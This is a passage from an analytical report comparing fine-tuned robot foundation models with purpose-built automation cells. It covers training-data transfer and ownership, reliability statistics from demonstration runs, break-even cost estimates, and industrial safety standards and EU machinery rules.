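| Pen insertion, 18.6 hours, early batch | 56.7% | 65.0% |
| Pen insertion, 13.6 hours, refined batch | 71.7% | 98.3% |
| Pen insertion, further recordings added | 85.0% | 93.3% |

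To explain the results, the researchers argue that the model can't match the stages of the old recordings to those of the new ones until the new robot can do a little of the task. Above a threshold of roughly 15–20% success, the old data helps a great deal, though there is little left to gain near 100%.

The early pen batch doesn't fit this explanation very well. At 56.7%, it was in the range where old data should help most, but it gained only 8.3 points, which could easily be chance. The quality of the new recordings may matter more. Operators had stricter training for the refined batches, and the team filtered out poor recordings. Both refined batches gained a lot from the old data, while both early batches gained little or nothing.

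Under either explanation, data from elsewhere adds to a customer's own recordings but doesn't replace them. It can still save a lot of recording time. On a separate plant-watering task, the team collected new recordings until they judged that the threshold had been crossed, then added the old data. This cut collection time from 8 hours to 1.5.

Generalist's comparison of eight pretraining datasets shows how much the source and mix of data can matter. Three outside partners, labeled A, B and C, recorded the data. Class 1 data covers specific tasks, Class 3 data shows people doing whatever they choose, and Class 2 is in between. Generalist pretrained a model on each dataset, fine-tuned it on ten sets of long tasks, and calculated two measures from recordings, without running a robot.

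The first measure is the squared error in predicting the next movement. The second, reverse KL divergence, is

D(q‖p) = E_q[log q(a) − log p(a)]

Here q describes the movements the model proposes, and p is a bell-shaped distribution centred on the person's recorded movement. The measure falls when the proposals are closer to that movement, but also when they are more varied. The table gives five of the eight results for the dexterity tasks, multiplied by 1,000. Lower is better for both measures.

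| Pretraining data | Prediction error | Reverse KL |
|---|---|---|
| Partner A, Class 2 | 3.062 | 1.887 |
| Partner A, Class 3 | 3.057 | 1.983 |
| Partner A, Classes 2 and 3 together | 3.160 | 1.841 |
| Partner B, Class 2, "objects" | 3.144 | 1.847 |
| Partner B, Class 2, "skills" | 3.020 | 1.826 |

Combining Partner A's two classes raised the prediction error by about 3% compared with either class alone, but lowered the reverse KL. According to Generalist, models that score low on both measures tend to do better when fine-tuned on demonstrations. A model with high error and low reverse KL tends to propose a wider range of movements, which can help it improve through reinforcement learning. The same extra data could therefore hurt a customer who fine-tunes once on demonstrations but help one whose robot keeps learning through reinforcement learning. Partner B's two datasets differ by 4% in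 prediction error, so what a supplier records matters as well as which supplier is chosen.

These partners are in the business of collecting data, and Generalist can tell them what to record next. It would have much less control over the data from a warehouse, which packs whatever its customers order. The differences are small, and nobody knows how they would affect success rates. Generalist doesn't give the sizes of the datasets, so the combined dataset may not have been larger.

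A provider can limit the harm by testing each update before it replaces the current model. *Physical AI* recommends comparing it with the frozen previous version, both at the site whose failures prompted the change and at other sites. Those other sites would include customers who contributed nothing to the update but could still be harmed by it.

### Who owns what the robots learn

A customer's recordings can show a competitor how to do the job. Neely (2026), in *Who owns the experience your AI learns?*, summarises a paper in which the consultancy Future Today Strategy Group warns that a company may pay for a deployment, contribute its workers' knowledge, and then see the provider sell the improvement to competitors. The paper's example is Path Robotics, which credits data from individual welding cells for improvements across its fleet. A manufacturer might weld faster and still lose its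 lead because its competitors also weld faster.

Removing names from a customer's data doesn't remove the customer's know-how. Brown (2026), in *Customer data for AI use*, imagines a manufacturer that gives a vendor twenty years of failure records and troubleshooting guides. Even after the vendor deletes employees' names, customers' identities and serial numbers, its system can still learn which faults the manufacturer takes seriously and which repairs worked. Similarly, a robot recording with every face blurred still shows the order in which an experienced packer puts things into a mailer.

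Vendors want the data because it includes faults they would struggle to stage. Aida and colleagues list gradual slips, jams and collisions that appear only after several steps of handling a return. The vendor can also apply what it learns from one robot to others at little extra cost. Alliance for Innovation and Infrastructure's *The Robot Is Not the Problem* (2026) describes a pipeline-inspection robot in West Texas whose data improves the models of robots in Alberta. The inspection that the Texan operator paid for also gave the manufacturer training data.

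Each customer also has a reason to withhold its data and let others share theirs. Warehouse A receives the benefit of B's data, G(B→A), whether or not it contributes. Its decision depends on how much its data helps its own robots, on any discount, and on how much it would lose if B caught up. Weave's result doesn't show whether other customers benefit, but it is commercially useful because half as many interventions gives a laundry a good reason of its own to share its recordings. A customer could ask for a private base model that includes its data, but somebody would have to pay for a separate pretraining run.

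Contracts can divide the rights in several ways. The law firm Loeb & Loeb's briefing *60 Seconds on Tech & Sourcing* advises buyers to settle who owns the data and anything derived from it, whether the vendor may train on it, and what the vendor may do with anonymised or combined data. *Who Owns What Robots Learn?* (Stapp, 2026) separates the rights to the source data, to training, to the model for one site, and to running that model.

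| Contract term | For the customer | For the data-return claim |
|---|---|---|
| Recordings train only the customer's own copy | Its methods stay out of competitors' robots | Other customers gain nothing from its data |
| The vendor may train on anonymised data | Protects people's identities, but not know-how | The data can still help others, if anonymising keeps the useful detail |
| The vendor may train the shared model freely | May benefit as Weave did, but so may competitors | Permission is no obstacle, and the result depends on transfer |
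| The customer keeps a perpetual licence to its site's configuration | Can keep using it after the contract ends | No direct effect, but sharing carries less risk of lock-in |

Stapp reports that large buyers now negotiate these terms directly. The customers with the most robots and the most valuable methods are therefore in the best position to keep their data out of the shared model. If they do, the provider will have many recordings of common jobs but few of the unusual ones, where the next customer would need the most help. The fleet experiments suggest that having less data overall would matter too, since performance on the phone task improved far more with 96 robots than with 16.

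According to Stapp, the EU's Data Act and US Federal Trade Commission settlements affect who can access data but often leave the model under the vendor's control. A customer that leaves might take its recordings and use them to fine-tune another company's base model, while the old provider keeps whatever its own model learned.

Stapp also notes that there is no straightforward way to measure one site's contribution to a shared model or to remove it afterwards. Without a measurement, the two sides have little basis for agreeing on a discount. Removal may still be practical, because providers often replace their base models. A provider could leave a departing customer's recordings out of the next pretraining run, and the contract could require this. Some influence might remain if the provider had also kept attempts by the customer's fine-tuned copy for training, as π0.7 was trained on the recorded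 attempts of earlier specialists. A contract that covers only the original demonstrations would not cover those attempts.

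## Where purpose-built systems still lead

A customer who buys a purpose-built cell can avoid most of the argument over training data, because much of the cell's reliability comes from clamps, rails and sensors. Engineers restrict what can happen at the station until few surprises remain, then program a response to each one.

### How a cell becomes reliable

The fastest circuit-board assembly machines place tens of thousands of components an hour. The components arrive on reels of tape, each in its own pocket, and the machine advances the tape one pocket at a time, so the next component always appears at the same spot. Rails hold the board, and a camera measures reference marks on it to correct for any offset. A nozzle lifts the component by suction. If a pressure sensor shows that the nozzle is empty, the machine tries the next pocket, and after several misses it stops and alerts an operator.

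A 99% success rate would be far too low for placing components on circuit boards. If a board has 500 components and the machine places each one correctly 99% of the time, fewer than one board in a hundred will be free of errors. At ten errors per million placements, 99.5% of boards will be free of errors.

Holding everything in place matters because positioning errors add up. If the errors from the part, its holder and the robot's own movement are independent, the standard deviation of the total is

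σ = √(σ_part² + σ_holder² + σ_robot²)

Suppose a pin has to land within half a millimetre of its target. If the errors are independent and normally distributed, with standard deviations of 0.1 millimetres each for the part and the holder and 0.05 for the robot, the combined standard deviation is 0.15 millimetres, and about one pin in 1,200 misses. If the holder is replaced by a camera that locates the part on a table with an error of 0.25 millimetres, the combined figure rises to 0.27, and about one pin in 15 misses, even though the robot is the same. In a welding cell, clamps act as the holder, gripping two pieces of metal so that the joint is always in the same place.

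Sensors and programmed recovery deal with many of the failures that remain. Let q be the chance that one attempt fails and d the chance that a sensor detects the failure. If the machine tries once more after each detected failure, the chance that the job still goes wrong is

q(1 − d) + dq²

The first term covers failures that the sensor misses, and the second covers jobs that fail twice. If the gripper misses 5% of items (q) and the sensor catches 98% of those misses (d), the cell fails about 0.35% of the time, or once in 290 jobs. The formula assumes that the second attempt is as likely to work as the first, which is too optimistic if the mailer is already torn. A robot running a fine-tuned model could use the same sensor and retry, so this part of the advantage comes from how the station is engineered rather than from the program that moves the arm.

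### Picking and sorting in warehouses

Products such as shampoo and socks can't be fed to a machine on a reel, so warehouse engineers standardize nearly everything except the products. Amazon's Vulcan is a stationary arm that picks items from storage pods and stows them in compartments. According to Rivière and Denain, it handles rigid books and fragile bags of sweets at close to a person's speed on each operation, and calls for help in the rare cases when it can't handle an item. It works in an area closed to people and can move only a short way up, down or sideways. Its force sensors measure how hard it is pressing on a full compartment.

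Some roboticists have estimated that such warehouse systems are more than 99% reliable, and possibly 99.9%. A system that is 99% reliable fails ten times as often as one that is 99.9% reliable. Both figures are estimates for this type of machine, so Vulcan's own rate could be different.

Figures from Ambi Robotics, which makes parcel-sorting machines for postal services and warehouses, allow a closer estimate. Ken Goldberg, a Berkeley roboticist and co-founder of Ambi, reports in *Closing the 100,000 Year "Data Gap" in Robotics* (*Science Robotics*, August 2025) that the company's machines had sorted more than 100 million packages while recording 22 years of robot data, and that they drop a package a few times an hour. Twenty-two years is about 193,000 hours, so the average machine sorted roughly 520 packages an hour. If "a few" means three, it dropped about 0.6% of them.

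That is a success rate of about 99.4%, close to the 99% that Generalist reports for GEN-1. But Ambi's figure comes from four years of customers' parcels, while GEN-1's comes from three tasks that its developer chose. Ambi's machines are also much faster than most robots that run general models. In its hour-long demonstration, for example, Figure's humanoid sorted packages about four times slower than an average worker.

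### The engineers' argument

Goldberg agrees that large models trained on enough data will eventually produce general-purpose robots, and disagrees only about how soon. The Robot Report notes that Elon Musk and NVIDIA's Jensen Huang expect humanoids to perform surgery and replace factory workers within a few years.

Goldberg argues against that timetable, starting with how little training data robots have compared with large vision-language models. A person would need about 100,000 years to read or view the text and images used to train one of those models. Robots need video paired with the commands that moved the robot, which is rarer, and the largest such dataset Goldberg knew of held about one year of it. Collecting a robot dataset of the same size at that rate would take 100,000 years.

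He then considers ways to speed this up. Simulation works well for robots that walk or fly, but handling objects depends on friction and tiny deformations that simulators get wrong, and an error of less than a millimetre can make a robot drop a glass of water. YouTube holds about 35,000 years of video, but researchers can't yet recover precise finger movements from flat images. The remaining source of data is robots that already do paid work, but general-purpose robots can't supply it until they are good enough for somebody to employ.

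Goldberg proposes starting with jobs where the objects vary but the task and surroundings don't, and using what he calls good old-fashioned engineering to make the robots reliable enough to sell. In a parcel sorter built this way, one program finds the parcel, another works out the joint angles that bring the gripper to it, a third plans a path that avoids collisions, and a controller makes the motors follow that path. When the machine drops a parcel, engineers can check each program separately and replace the one at fault. A single network that turns images into movements has no separate programs to check, so the usual remedy is more data. Goldberg expects working machines to collect data that improves them and helps with related skills. Ambi, for example, went from sorting parcels to stacking them.

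The argument is about how to combine learning with engineering, and Ambi Robotics pretrains models too. It trained PRIME-1 on parcel-handling data, and it has more than 200,000 hours of such data from customers' sites. The company built the model to find out how reliability grows with pretraining data from a single industry. Ambi judged that the published success rates of general robot models were "well short" of what industrial automation needs.

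Rodney Brooks, an MIT roboticist who co-founded the vacuum-cleaner maker iRobot, argues in his 2025 essay *Why Today's Humanoids Won't Learn Dexterity* that the billions going into humanoids won't make them dexterous. His main reason is that companies train the robots largely on video and recorded movement, which leave out the pressure and slip that people feel when they handle things. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reports in *Fortune* that Brooks calls the idea of humanoids as all-purpose assistants "pure fantasy thinking".

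Goldberg worries that there is too little data, a problem that would shrink as recordings accumulate. Brooks worries that the data lacks information about touch. If he is right, more of the same video will not teach a robot how hard to squeeze a shampoo bottle, and somebody will have to build better hands and record touch data from them.

The wider field is also divided. *Data will solve robotics and automation* (Amato, Hutchinson and colleagues, 2025) sets out both sides of a debate that closed a major robotics conference in Atlanta. One of the six speakers was Russ Tedrake, an MIT researcher who also works at the Toyota Research Institute, where the blind trials of pretraining took place. MIT CSAIL's *MIT roboticists debate the future of robotics* quotes him as saying afterwards that "we'll probably need both data and models", and that it remains unsettled which will take the lead.

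### How the model builders answer

Generalist replies that industrial robots are fast and reliable because their surroundings are tightly controlled. It wants to reach the same standard "via intelligence instead of restriction". In its example, GEN-1 sorts car parts into kits. If something knocks a washer out of position in the gripper, GEN-1 may put the washer down and pick it up again, push it partway into its slot to turn it, or use the other hand. In a conventional cell, engineers would have to program each recovery in advance or have the cell stop. Generalist admits that such improvisation can also be a liability.

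Builders also think that earlier models were too small. Generalist links the early plateau of its one-billion-weight models to Moravec's paradox, the observation that perception and dexterity, which people find effortless, take far more computation than abstract reasoning. *Import AI 466* (Clark, 2026) reports that the start-up Sunday similarly thinks the best route to robots that generalise is a larger pretrained model tuned on a small amount of high-quality data.

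Results from 2026 have weakened Goldberg's estimate, which assumes that people go on collecting data at the 2025 rate. By April 2026, Generalist had more than half a million hours (about 57 years) of physical work recorded by people wearing devices. At the rate people upload video to Figure's app, it would collect 100,000 years of video in about 56 years. None of this is robot data in Goldberg's sense, but pretraining on Figure's videos helped its robots a great deal in unfamiliar homes, so such video is clearly useful even if nobody can extract exact finger positions from it. Goldberg's point about precision still stands, because a connector can't be a centimetre out of place the way a towel or a duvet can.

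Brooks's argument has fared a little better. Physical Intelligence's robot could turn a key in a lock, which the designer of that challenge called "a crazy hard precision skill especially without any force sensing", but it took about five times as long as a person. The battery maker CATL says its humanoids plug connectors into battery packs with 99% reliability and at human speed, even though the connectors hang on flexible cables that twist and sag. If that figure holds up, humanoids can learn at least one delicate job. But the job involves one product in one factory, which is work that purpose-built machines usually do well, so it is weak evidence for the general dexterity that Brooks doubts.

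The builders' strongest results are GEN-1's 99% average success rate and its speed. The model folds a box in about 12 seconds, nearly three times as fast as earlier models, and packs a phone in 15.5 seconds. But Generalist says some jobs need more than 99%.

### What an unbroken run proves

How good 99% is depends on how fast the robot works. At r items an hour and a success rate of p, a station has r(1 − p) failures an hour. At 150 items an hour, roughly the middle of the range on Ultra's chart, a 99% success rate means 1.5 failures an hour, or one every 40 minutes. (Ultra's 96.4% autonomy can't go into this formula, because it probably measures time rather than parcels.)

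If each failure takes someone two minutes to clear, the station loses three minutes an hour, which is tolerable. But 20 such stations would produce 30 failures an hour, enough to keep one person busy full time.

To find out whether a robot really reaches 99%, testers have to let it run and count. Suppose it completes n independent attempts without a failure. If its true failure rate is f, the chance of such a run is (1 − f)^n. The highest failure rate that is still plausible, at the usual 95% level, is the one that makes this chance 5%:

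(1 − f)^n = 0.05, so f ≈ −ln(0.05)/n ≈ 3/n

Statisticians call this the rule of three. The table gives the length of the perfect run that would be needed, under this rule, to demonstrate each success rate.

| Success rate | Failures an hour at 150 items | Failures in an eight-hour shift | Perfect run needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 1.5 | 12 | 300 |
| 99.9% | 0.15 | 1.2 | 3,000 |
| 99.99% | 0.015 | 0.12 | 30,000 |

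At 150 items an hour, the shortest of these runs takes two hours and the longest takes 200. The time required is one reason that purpose-built systems have better evidence. A machine that has worked in a warehouse for a year has made hundreds of thousands of attempts, while a laboratory robot may have made a few hundred.

Generalist has published several long runs of GEN-1 without intervention. The next table treats each one as a random sample of the robot's work.

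| Task | Items in a row | Highest plausible failure rate | Failures an hour at 150 items |
|---|---|---|---|
| Folding T-shirts | 86 | 3.5% | 5.2 |
| Packing phones | over 100 | 3.0% | 4.5 |
| Servicing robot vacuums | over 200 | 1.5% | 2.3 |
| Folding boxes | over 200 | 1.5% | 2.3 |
| Packing blocks | over 1,800 | 0.17% | 0.25 |

Only the run with blocks is long enough to demonstrate a success rate above 99%. The T-shirt run had 86 shirts, which is too few to tell whether the robot spoils one shirt in thirty or almost never spoils one.

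Even these limits are too generous, because a company picks which runs to show. Suppose a robot fails 2% of the time, which is worse than the 1.5% limit for vacuums and boxes. The chance that its next 200 attempts all succeed is 0.98^200, or under 2%. But over 10,000 attempts, the robot gets a fresh start after each of about 200 failures, and the expected number of perfect runs of at least 200 is

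10,000 × 0.02 × 0.98^200 ≈ 3.5

The chance of at least one flawless run of 200 is about 97%, so a company with that much footage could almost certainly find one from a robot that doesn't reach 99%. Generalist doesn't report how many attempts its runs come from, so an outsider can't correct for the selection. Announcing the start time beforehand and publishing whatever happens would solve the problem.

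The run of 1,800 blocks is harder to dismiss, because a robot with a 2% failure rate would have practically no chance of such a run in any realistic amount of footage. But the rule of three also assumes that the attempts are independent, and these all took place at the same table, with the same light, the same camera position and much the same kind of block. The run is therefore good evidence of how the robot performs at that table, but much weaker evidence of how it would perform at another. A run without interventions may also include failures, since a robot can fold a shirt without help and still leave it unfit to sell.

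### Amazon's shared model and its abandoned machine

Amazon runs robots in more than 300 facilities, according to The Robot Report, and most of these robots are engineered for particular jobs. The company is also building a large shared model for robots, FAR-1, which its Frontier AI & Robotics laboratory presented in December 2026 (Le Monde Informatique, *Amazon dévoile FAR-1, un modèle multimodal dédié à la robotique*, 2026). FAR-1 has 62 billion weights and takes in camera images, text and depth maps. It can outline the objects in a scene, estimate their distance, and generate images of what may happen next.

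Robot developers have often used separate programs for these jobs. FAR-1 combines them in one model, and Amazon wants to build navigation and object-handling systems on it. On a test of outlining objects named in ordinary words, FAR-1 scored 58.1, against 54.1 for Meta's specialised SAM 3. The test measures only perception, so a robot that outlines a mailer perfectly could still tear it. FAR-1 can give a short answer about a new camera image in under 200 milliseconds, which allows around five answers a second. A robot arm needs commands far more often, so another program has to control it between answers.

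A shared model of this type fits easily into a purpose-built cell. The model would find the socks, and a conventional planner would move the arm to them, in a station engineers had designed for the task. This is close to the combination Goldberg recommends, except that the vision program comes from a general model. Amazon also avoids the dispute over customers' data, because it owns the warehouses, robots and recordings.

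Amazon's Blue Jay is a reason not to assume that purpose-built machines always succeed. In October 2025, *Introducing Blue Jay and Project Eluna* (Greenawalt, 2025) announced a system of coordinated arms that did the work of three separate robot stations. Amazon had taken it from concept to production in just over a year, compared with three or more for earlier systems, by testing dozens of prototypes in simulation. At a site in South Carolina, it could already handle about 75% of the item types Amazon stores.

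On 25 February 2026, four months after the announcement, Amazon added a note saying that it no longer uses Blue Jay, though the underlying technology will continue to support its employees. It gave no reason. Blue Jay may have been limited by handling only 75% of item types. If each item in an order had an independent 75% chance of being suitable, Blue Jay could have completed 42% of three-item orders without another station. The cause may equally have been cost, maintenance or a change in how Amazon wanted to run its sites.

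Blue Jay also shows a bias in comparisons between the two approaches. The purpose-built systems that people cite for their reliability are the ones still running, because companies scrap the others, often quietly. Comparing them with every robot model, including the early ones, makes building a purpose-built system look less risky than it is.

### Three kinds of robot at one Siemens site

Siemens has tried several approaches in Erlangen, Germany, where it makes power electronics and automation equipment, including a purpose-built packing line developed with the packaging firm Storopack. Driverless vehicles bring the cartons, a machine unfolds the shipping boxes, and robots put the products inside. Another robot then cushions and seals each box, using AI to place the padding. The line needs almost no manual work. It does much the same job as the warehouse's packing station, but it handles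 boxed products, which are far easier to pick up than socks.

The site has also tested a wheeled humanoid from the British company Humanoid. The Next Web's *A humanoid robot passed an eight-hour factory shift at Siemens’ Erlangen plant* (2026) reports that it moved 60 containers an hour for over eight hours, with a success rate above 90%. The article calls this a deployment, but Siemens says it "successfully tested" the robot. By the earlier formula, that success rate allows up to six failures an hour, or 48 in a shift. This is four times as many as a station that handles 150 items an hour at 99%. The test was encouraging, but few factories would keep a machine that failed every ten minutes.

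The third project concerns the reels that feed the placement machines. Suppliers pack the reels in boxes of many sizes, with different padding, and somebody has to unpack each box. Siemens is developing robots with broadly pretrained models for this job (Daws, 2026, *Siemens robot foundation models unpack component reels*). The whole company handles about 5.3 million reels a year in roughly 600,000 packages, according to Elektronikpraxis' *Physical AI automatisiert unberechenbare Wareneingänge bei Siemens*.

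That comes to about nine reels per package and, over 250 working days, 2,400 packages a day across all of Siemens. A purpose-built unpacking machine would need standard boxes, which Siemens would have to persuade its suppliers to use. A general model looks better suited to the work, especially as a person can open any package the robot can't. If the robots needed help with 1% of packages, people would have to open 24 a day. The placement machine further down the line can be so precise because a person or robot has already turned a messy delivery into a row of identical reels.

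Purpose-built equipment is also becoming quicker to change, which weakens a common argument for shared models. To set up automatic inspection of a new circuit board, Siemens engineers used to spend several weeks waiting for physical prototypes, photographing them and training the vision system. They now train it on realistic images generated from the board's digital design, which Siemens says can cut the engineering effort for a new board by up to 85%. Machine Design's *Factory Tour*, from a press visit that Siemens sponsored, reports that the company also tests its robot cells in simulation before running them, which avoids expensive collisions.

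### Which jobs suit which approach

An essay in McCormick's newsletter *Not Boring* argues that robots will advance by handling more and more variability, meaning a wider range of tasks, surroundings and unusual cases. Variability is probably the best single guide to choosing a system, but volume, tolerance and the consequences of a failure can outweigh it.

| Feature of the job | Favours a purpose-built cell | Favours a fine-tuned shared model |
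|---|---|---|
| Volume | Thousands of items an hour, for years | A few hundred a day, or short runs |
| Variety | One part, or parts that arrive in a fixed position | Soft, mixed or badly packed items |
| Tolerance | Fractions of a millimetre | A centimetre or more |
| Cost of a failure | A ruined product or a stopped line | A few seconds of somebody's time |

High volume favours a purpose-built cell partly because failures become more frequent as volume rises. At 30,000 placements an hour, even 99.9% reliability would mean 30 errors an hour. But high-volume sites can also move away from fixed machinery. Staples Canada replaced conveyors with robots at its largest fulfilment centre, which handles nearly half its national online orders.

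How much harm a failure does depends heavily on when somebody notices it. If the robot drops the socks beside the mailer, a worker can put them in within seconds. If it sticks on the wrong label, the parcel goes to a stranger, and the warehouse has to replace the order and deal with the complaint. A barcode scanner at the end of the belt would catch most wrong labels before the parcels ship, and adding one may help the customer more than another thousand demonstrations would.

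Many jobs contain both kinds of work, and a single station can use both approaches. At the packing station, a feeder, a sealing machine and a label applicator can do the steps that never vary. A fine-tuned model would then only have to learn to put the products into the open mailer, which is one skill instead of four.

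## What each further deployment costs

Each purpose-built cell needs its own engineering, while the developer of a shared base model pays for pretraining once and can spread that cost over all its customers. The shared base is cheaper overall only if there are enough customers and each needs less work than a new cell would.

### The break-even number

Let B be the cost of pretraining, a the cost of adapting the model to one deployment, and v the cost of testing and supporting that deployment over its working life. With a shared base, k deployments cost

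B + k(a + v)

If b is the cost of engineering one purpose-built system and w the cost of testing and supporting it, k such systems cost

k(b + w)

The two totals are equal at

k* = B / [(b + w) − (a + v)]

The denominator is the amount each deployment saves by using the shared base. After more than k* deployments, the total savings exceed the cost of pretraining. If a + v is at least as large as b + w, there is no break-even number, because each new deployment saves nothing or loses money. The formula leaves out the cost of the robot arm, on the assumption that both systems need a similar one.

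Customers don't pay B directly, but to recover it, a vendor has to charge an average of at least a + v + B/k. Until k reaches k*, that minimum is higher than the price of a purpose-built cell. A vendor that charges less than the minimum is using its investors' money to cover the difference, and the price will probably rise if the investors stop doing so.

### An example with invented figures

All the dollar amounts in this example are invented. They cover one packing station that works one shift a day for three years.

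| Term | What it pays for | Invented amount |
|---|---|---|
| B | Pretraining | $300 million |
| a | Set-up and fine-tuning ($20,000), plus $200 per hour of demonstrations | $20,200 with one hour |
| v | Testing, safety assessment and maintenance ($60,000), plus a sixth of a remote worker ($30,000) | $90,000 |
| b | Engineering a purpose-built cell | $200,000 |
| w | Testing, safety assessment and maintenance | $60,000 |

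The shared base saves $260,000 − $110,200 = $149,800 per station, so the break-even number is 2,003 stations. The next table shows how this number changes with the hours of demonstrations and the number of robots each remote worker looks after. A full-time remote worker costs $180,000 over the three years.

| Hours of demonstrations | One robot per worker | Two | Six | Twenty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
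| 1 | never | 3,341 | 2,003 | 1,757 |
| 100 | never | 4,286 | 2,308 | 1,987 |
| 550 | never | never | 7,500 | 4,919 |

With six robots per remote worker, increasing the data from one hour to a hundred raises the break-even number by only 15%, while cutting the ratio to two robots per worker raises it by 67%. If each robot needs its own remote worker, the shared base never pays for itself, however little data it needs. The three- to fivefold data saving that Toyota measured would be worth about $15,000 on a job that took a hundred hours of data from scratch, which is useful but small next to the other costs.

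Very large amounts of data do change the result. If one station needed the 550 hours of task data behind GEN-0's best results, the recordings alone would cost $110,000. Above 750 hours, there would be no break-even number even with six robots per worker.

The formula also assumes that engineers design every purpose-built cell from scratch. Suppose each customer installs the same cell in forty warehouses, and $120,000 of the $200,000 is design work done only once. The average engineering cost then falls to $83,000 a cell, and the break-even number rises to 9,147. The adaptation cost would also fall if one fine-tuned copy worked in all forty warehouses, but nobody has published a warehouse test of this. A shared base model therefore has its clearest cost advantage when customers have many different jobs, because a cell builder can't reuse much of the design.

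### What investors have paid for pretraining

Funding gives a rough upper limit for B. The Robot Report's *Physical Intelligence raises $600M to advance robot foundation models* (2025) put Physical Intelligence's total funding at $1.1 billion in November 2025. That money also pays for partnerships, staff and robots, and the company had probably not spent all of it. If pretraining had cost the full $1.1 billion, the example's break-even number would be 7,344.

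Generalist seems to have spent much less. According to Sacra's *Generalist*, a profile by an investor-research firm, the company had raised about $140 million before a $400 million round in June 2026. GEN-1 came out that April, so unless Generalist had other income, it must have developed both GEN-0 and GEN-1 for no more than about $140 million. That would put the break-even number at 935.

B depends heavily on the source of the data. The Robot Report's *Generalist introduces GEN-1 general-purpose model for physical AI* (2026) notes that earlier general models with success rates above 90% relied on large sets of recordings from steered robots, which are expensive to collect. GEN-1's half a million hours of recordings, mostly from cheap wearable devices, would cost $10 million at an invented price of $20 an hour, compared with $100 million for the same hours on steered robots at the example's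 $200 an hour.

Vendors that want to keep up with competitors also have to pay for pretraining more than once. Suppose a vendor pretrains three base models during a station's three years, at $300 million each, and the station moves to a new copy both times the base changes, with $15,000 of testing per move. Pretraining then costs $900 million, the saving per station falls to $119,800, and the break-even point rises from 2,003 stations to 7,513.

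A customer can avoid paying for B by fine-tuning an open model such as π0.5, whose weights are free. The shared base is then cheaper from the first deployment if a + v is less than b + w. But judging by Skrodelis's 87 checkpoints, a can be high for a customer without a vendor's help.

### How many robots one person can watch

The number of robots one remote worker can look after depends on how often the robots need help and whether they need it at the same time. If Ultra's 96.4% autonomy refers to time, a robot needs a person for 3.6% of its shift. One person could then look after at most 27 robots, and only if their calls for help never overlapped.

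In practice, they would overlap. If each of n robots needs help for a share p of the time, independently of the others, the chance that at least one other robot needs help when a call arrives is

1 − (1 − p)^(n−1)

If each robot needs help 3.6% of the time, the chance that a robot calls for help while another already needs it is 17% with six robots and about 50% with twenty. The real figures would be somewhat higher, because a robot waiting for help overlaps with more of the later calls. A waiting robot also packs nothing, so the cheapest number of robots per worker is well below 27.

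Some failures also need a person in the building. A remote worker can steer the gripper back to a bottle, but can't wipe up spilled shampoo or reload the label printer. A warehouse that already has staff nearby may be able to give them this work. At a site with one robot and nobody else on the shift, on-site help could cost more than the remote supervision.

### Why testing may not get cheaper

Better base models should reduce a, but v accounts for most of the cost in the example. Even if adaptation were free, the break-even number would fall only from 2,003 to 1,765.

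Each fine-tuned copy needs its own test, however little data it took to train. Demonstrating a 99.9% success rate would take 3,000 parcels in a row without a failure, or 20 hours at 150 parcels an hour. A vendor could reuse some evidence from other customers, but only as far as their products, robots and buildings are similar.

Safety assessment is also tied to the individual station. ISO's *Robotics — Safety requirements* (2025), part 2 of the standard ISO 10218, applies to industrial robots installed for a particular job, including in warehouses. The standard's term for the whole installation is a "robot application", which includes the robot, gripper, workpieces, task program and supporting equipment. Hazards often differ between applications. For example, a robot handling hot metal bolts is more dangerous than one handling boxes of tissues, even if the arms are identical. The new edition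 also avoids the term "collaborative robot", because engineers can validate only a particular application as safe for people to work beside.

A fine-tuned copy serves as the robot's task program, so replacing it changes a part of the machine that the safety assessment covered. Not every update needs a full new assessment. If the new copy uses the same gripper, products, speed limit and working area, most of the hazards will be the same, but somebody has to check that they are.

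Customers who build their own stations may not realise that this job is theirs. Nelson Shea, a safety specialist at Universal Robots, has chaired the ISO group on industrial robot safety. In *Warning! Explicit Content* (2025), she points out that many users buy equipment and assemble it themselves without realising that Part 2 applies to them. It would also apply to a company that buys an arm and fine-tunes a rented model for it.

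The American version of the standard adds a third part with duties for users. Robotics and Automation News (2026) explains that risks often come less from the robot itself than from the way people use, rearrange or maintain its cell. For robots on wheels, ANSI's *Industrial Mobile Robots* (2026) emphasizes managing changes to both the application and its surroundings. These duties also apply to users of purpose-built cells, so the cost of a first assessment appears in both v and w and largely cancels out. The costs differ later if the owner of the shared model updates it several times while the purpose-built cell runs the same program for years.

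### European rules on software changes

The European Union's *Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council on machinery* (2023) deals with software changes more directly and still takes effect on 20 January 2027. *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* (2026), published by the French occupational risk organisation EUROGIP, confirmed that date in August 2026, after the EU had amended the regulation through its Digital Omnibus on AI.

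Under the regulation, a change to a machine already in use can be a "substantial modification" even if it is purely digital. Whoever makes such a change takes on the manufacturer's legal duties for the affected machine, including a new conformity assessment, which is the procedure for showing that the machine meets the safety requirements. But a change is substantial only if all of the following are true:

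- The manufacturer didn't foresee or plan it.
- It creates a new hazard or increases an existing risk.
- The machine then needs either new guards or protective devices that require changes to its safety control system, or extra measures to keep it stable or strong enough.

Most new copies at the packing station would probably not count as substantial modifications. A copy that handles a new brand of mailer at the same speed, behind the same guards, adds little risk. A copy fine-tuned to open cartons with a knife might be a substantial modification if the manufacturer hadn't planned for it and the station needed a new guard connected to its safety controls. The warehouse could then become the legal manufacturer of the modified station just by fine-tuning the model.

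Vendors can reduce this cost by planning for updates from the start. The manufacturer's risk assessment has to cover any software updates the manufacturer foresees when it sells the machine. A vendor could define a range of products, speeds and movements, assess the station for all of them, and allow any fine-tuned copy that stays within that range. This would make the first assessment more expensive but later ones much cheaper.

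Keeping the learned model out of the safety system also helps limit costs. The regulation requires outside assessment of safety components that use machine learning and have "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour". AI that only automates work or improves performance doesn't perform a safety function, according to a UK government memorandum on the amended rules. The memorandum is included in the *Published Replacement EU Act Assessment of Impact* (2026) from the Department for the Economy in Northern Ireland, where the regulation will also apply. If a conventional scanner stops the arm whenever a person comes near, and fixed limits control its speed and force, a new packing model shouldn't need outside assessment as a safety component. The European Commission has until 2 August 2028 to add detailed requirements for high-risk AI in machinery, so these costs could still change.

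The European Union will require the control systems of self-evolving machines to keep them within a "defined task and movement space". This could conflict with a selling point of general models, their ability to improvise. GEN-1.5 sorted blocks by colour when it was supposed to put one in a bowl, and such improvisations could fall outside the defined task. It isn't clear whether the rule would apply to a model whose weights stay fixed between updates. An owner who wanted to be safe could easily limit where the arm can go, but would also have to limit what it does there, which is much harder.

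### Depending on a hosted model

A customer of the Pi API doesn't have to buy or maintain computers to run the model, and Physical Intelligence says it can update the models quickly. However, the station depends on the network and the vendor.

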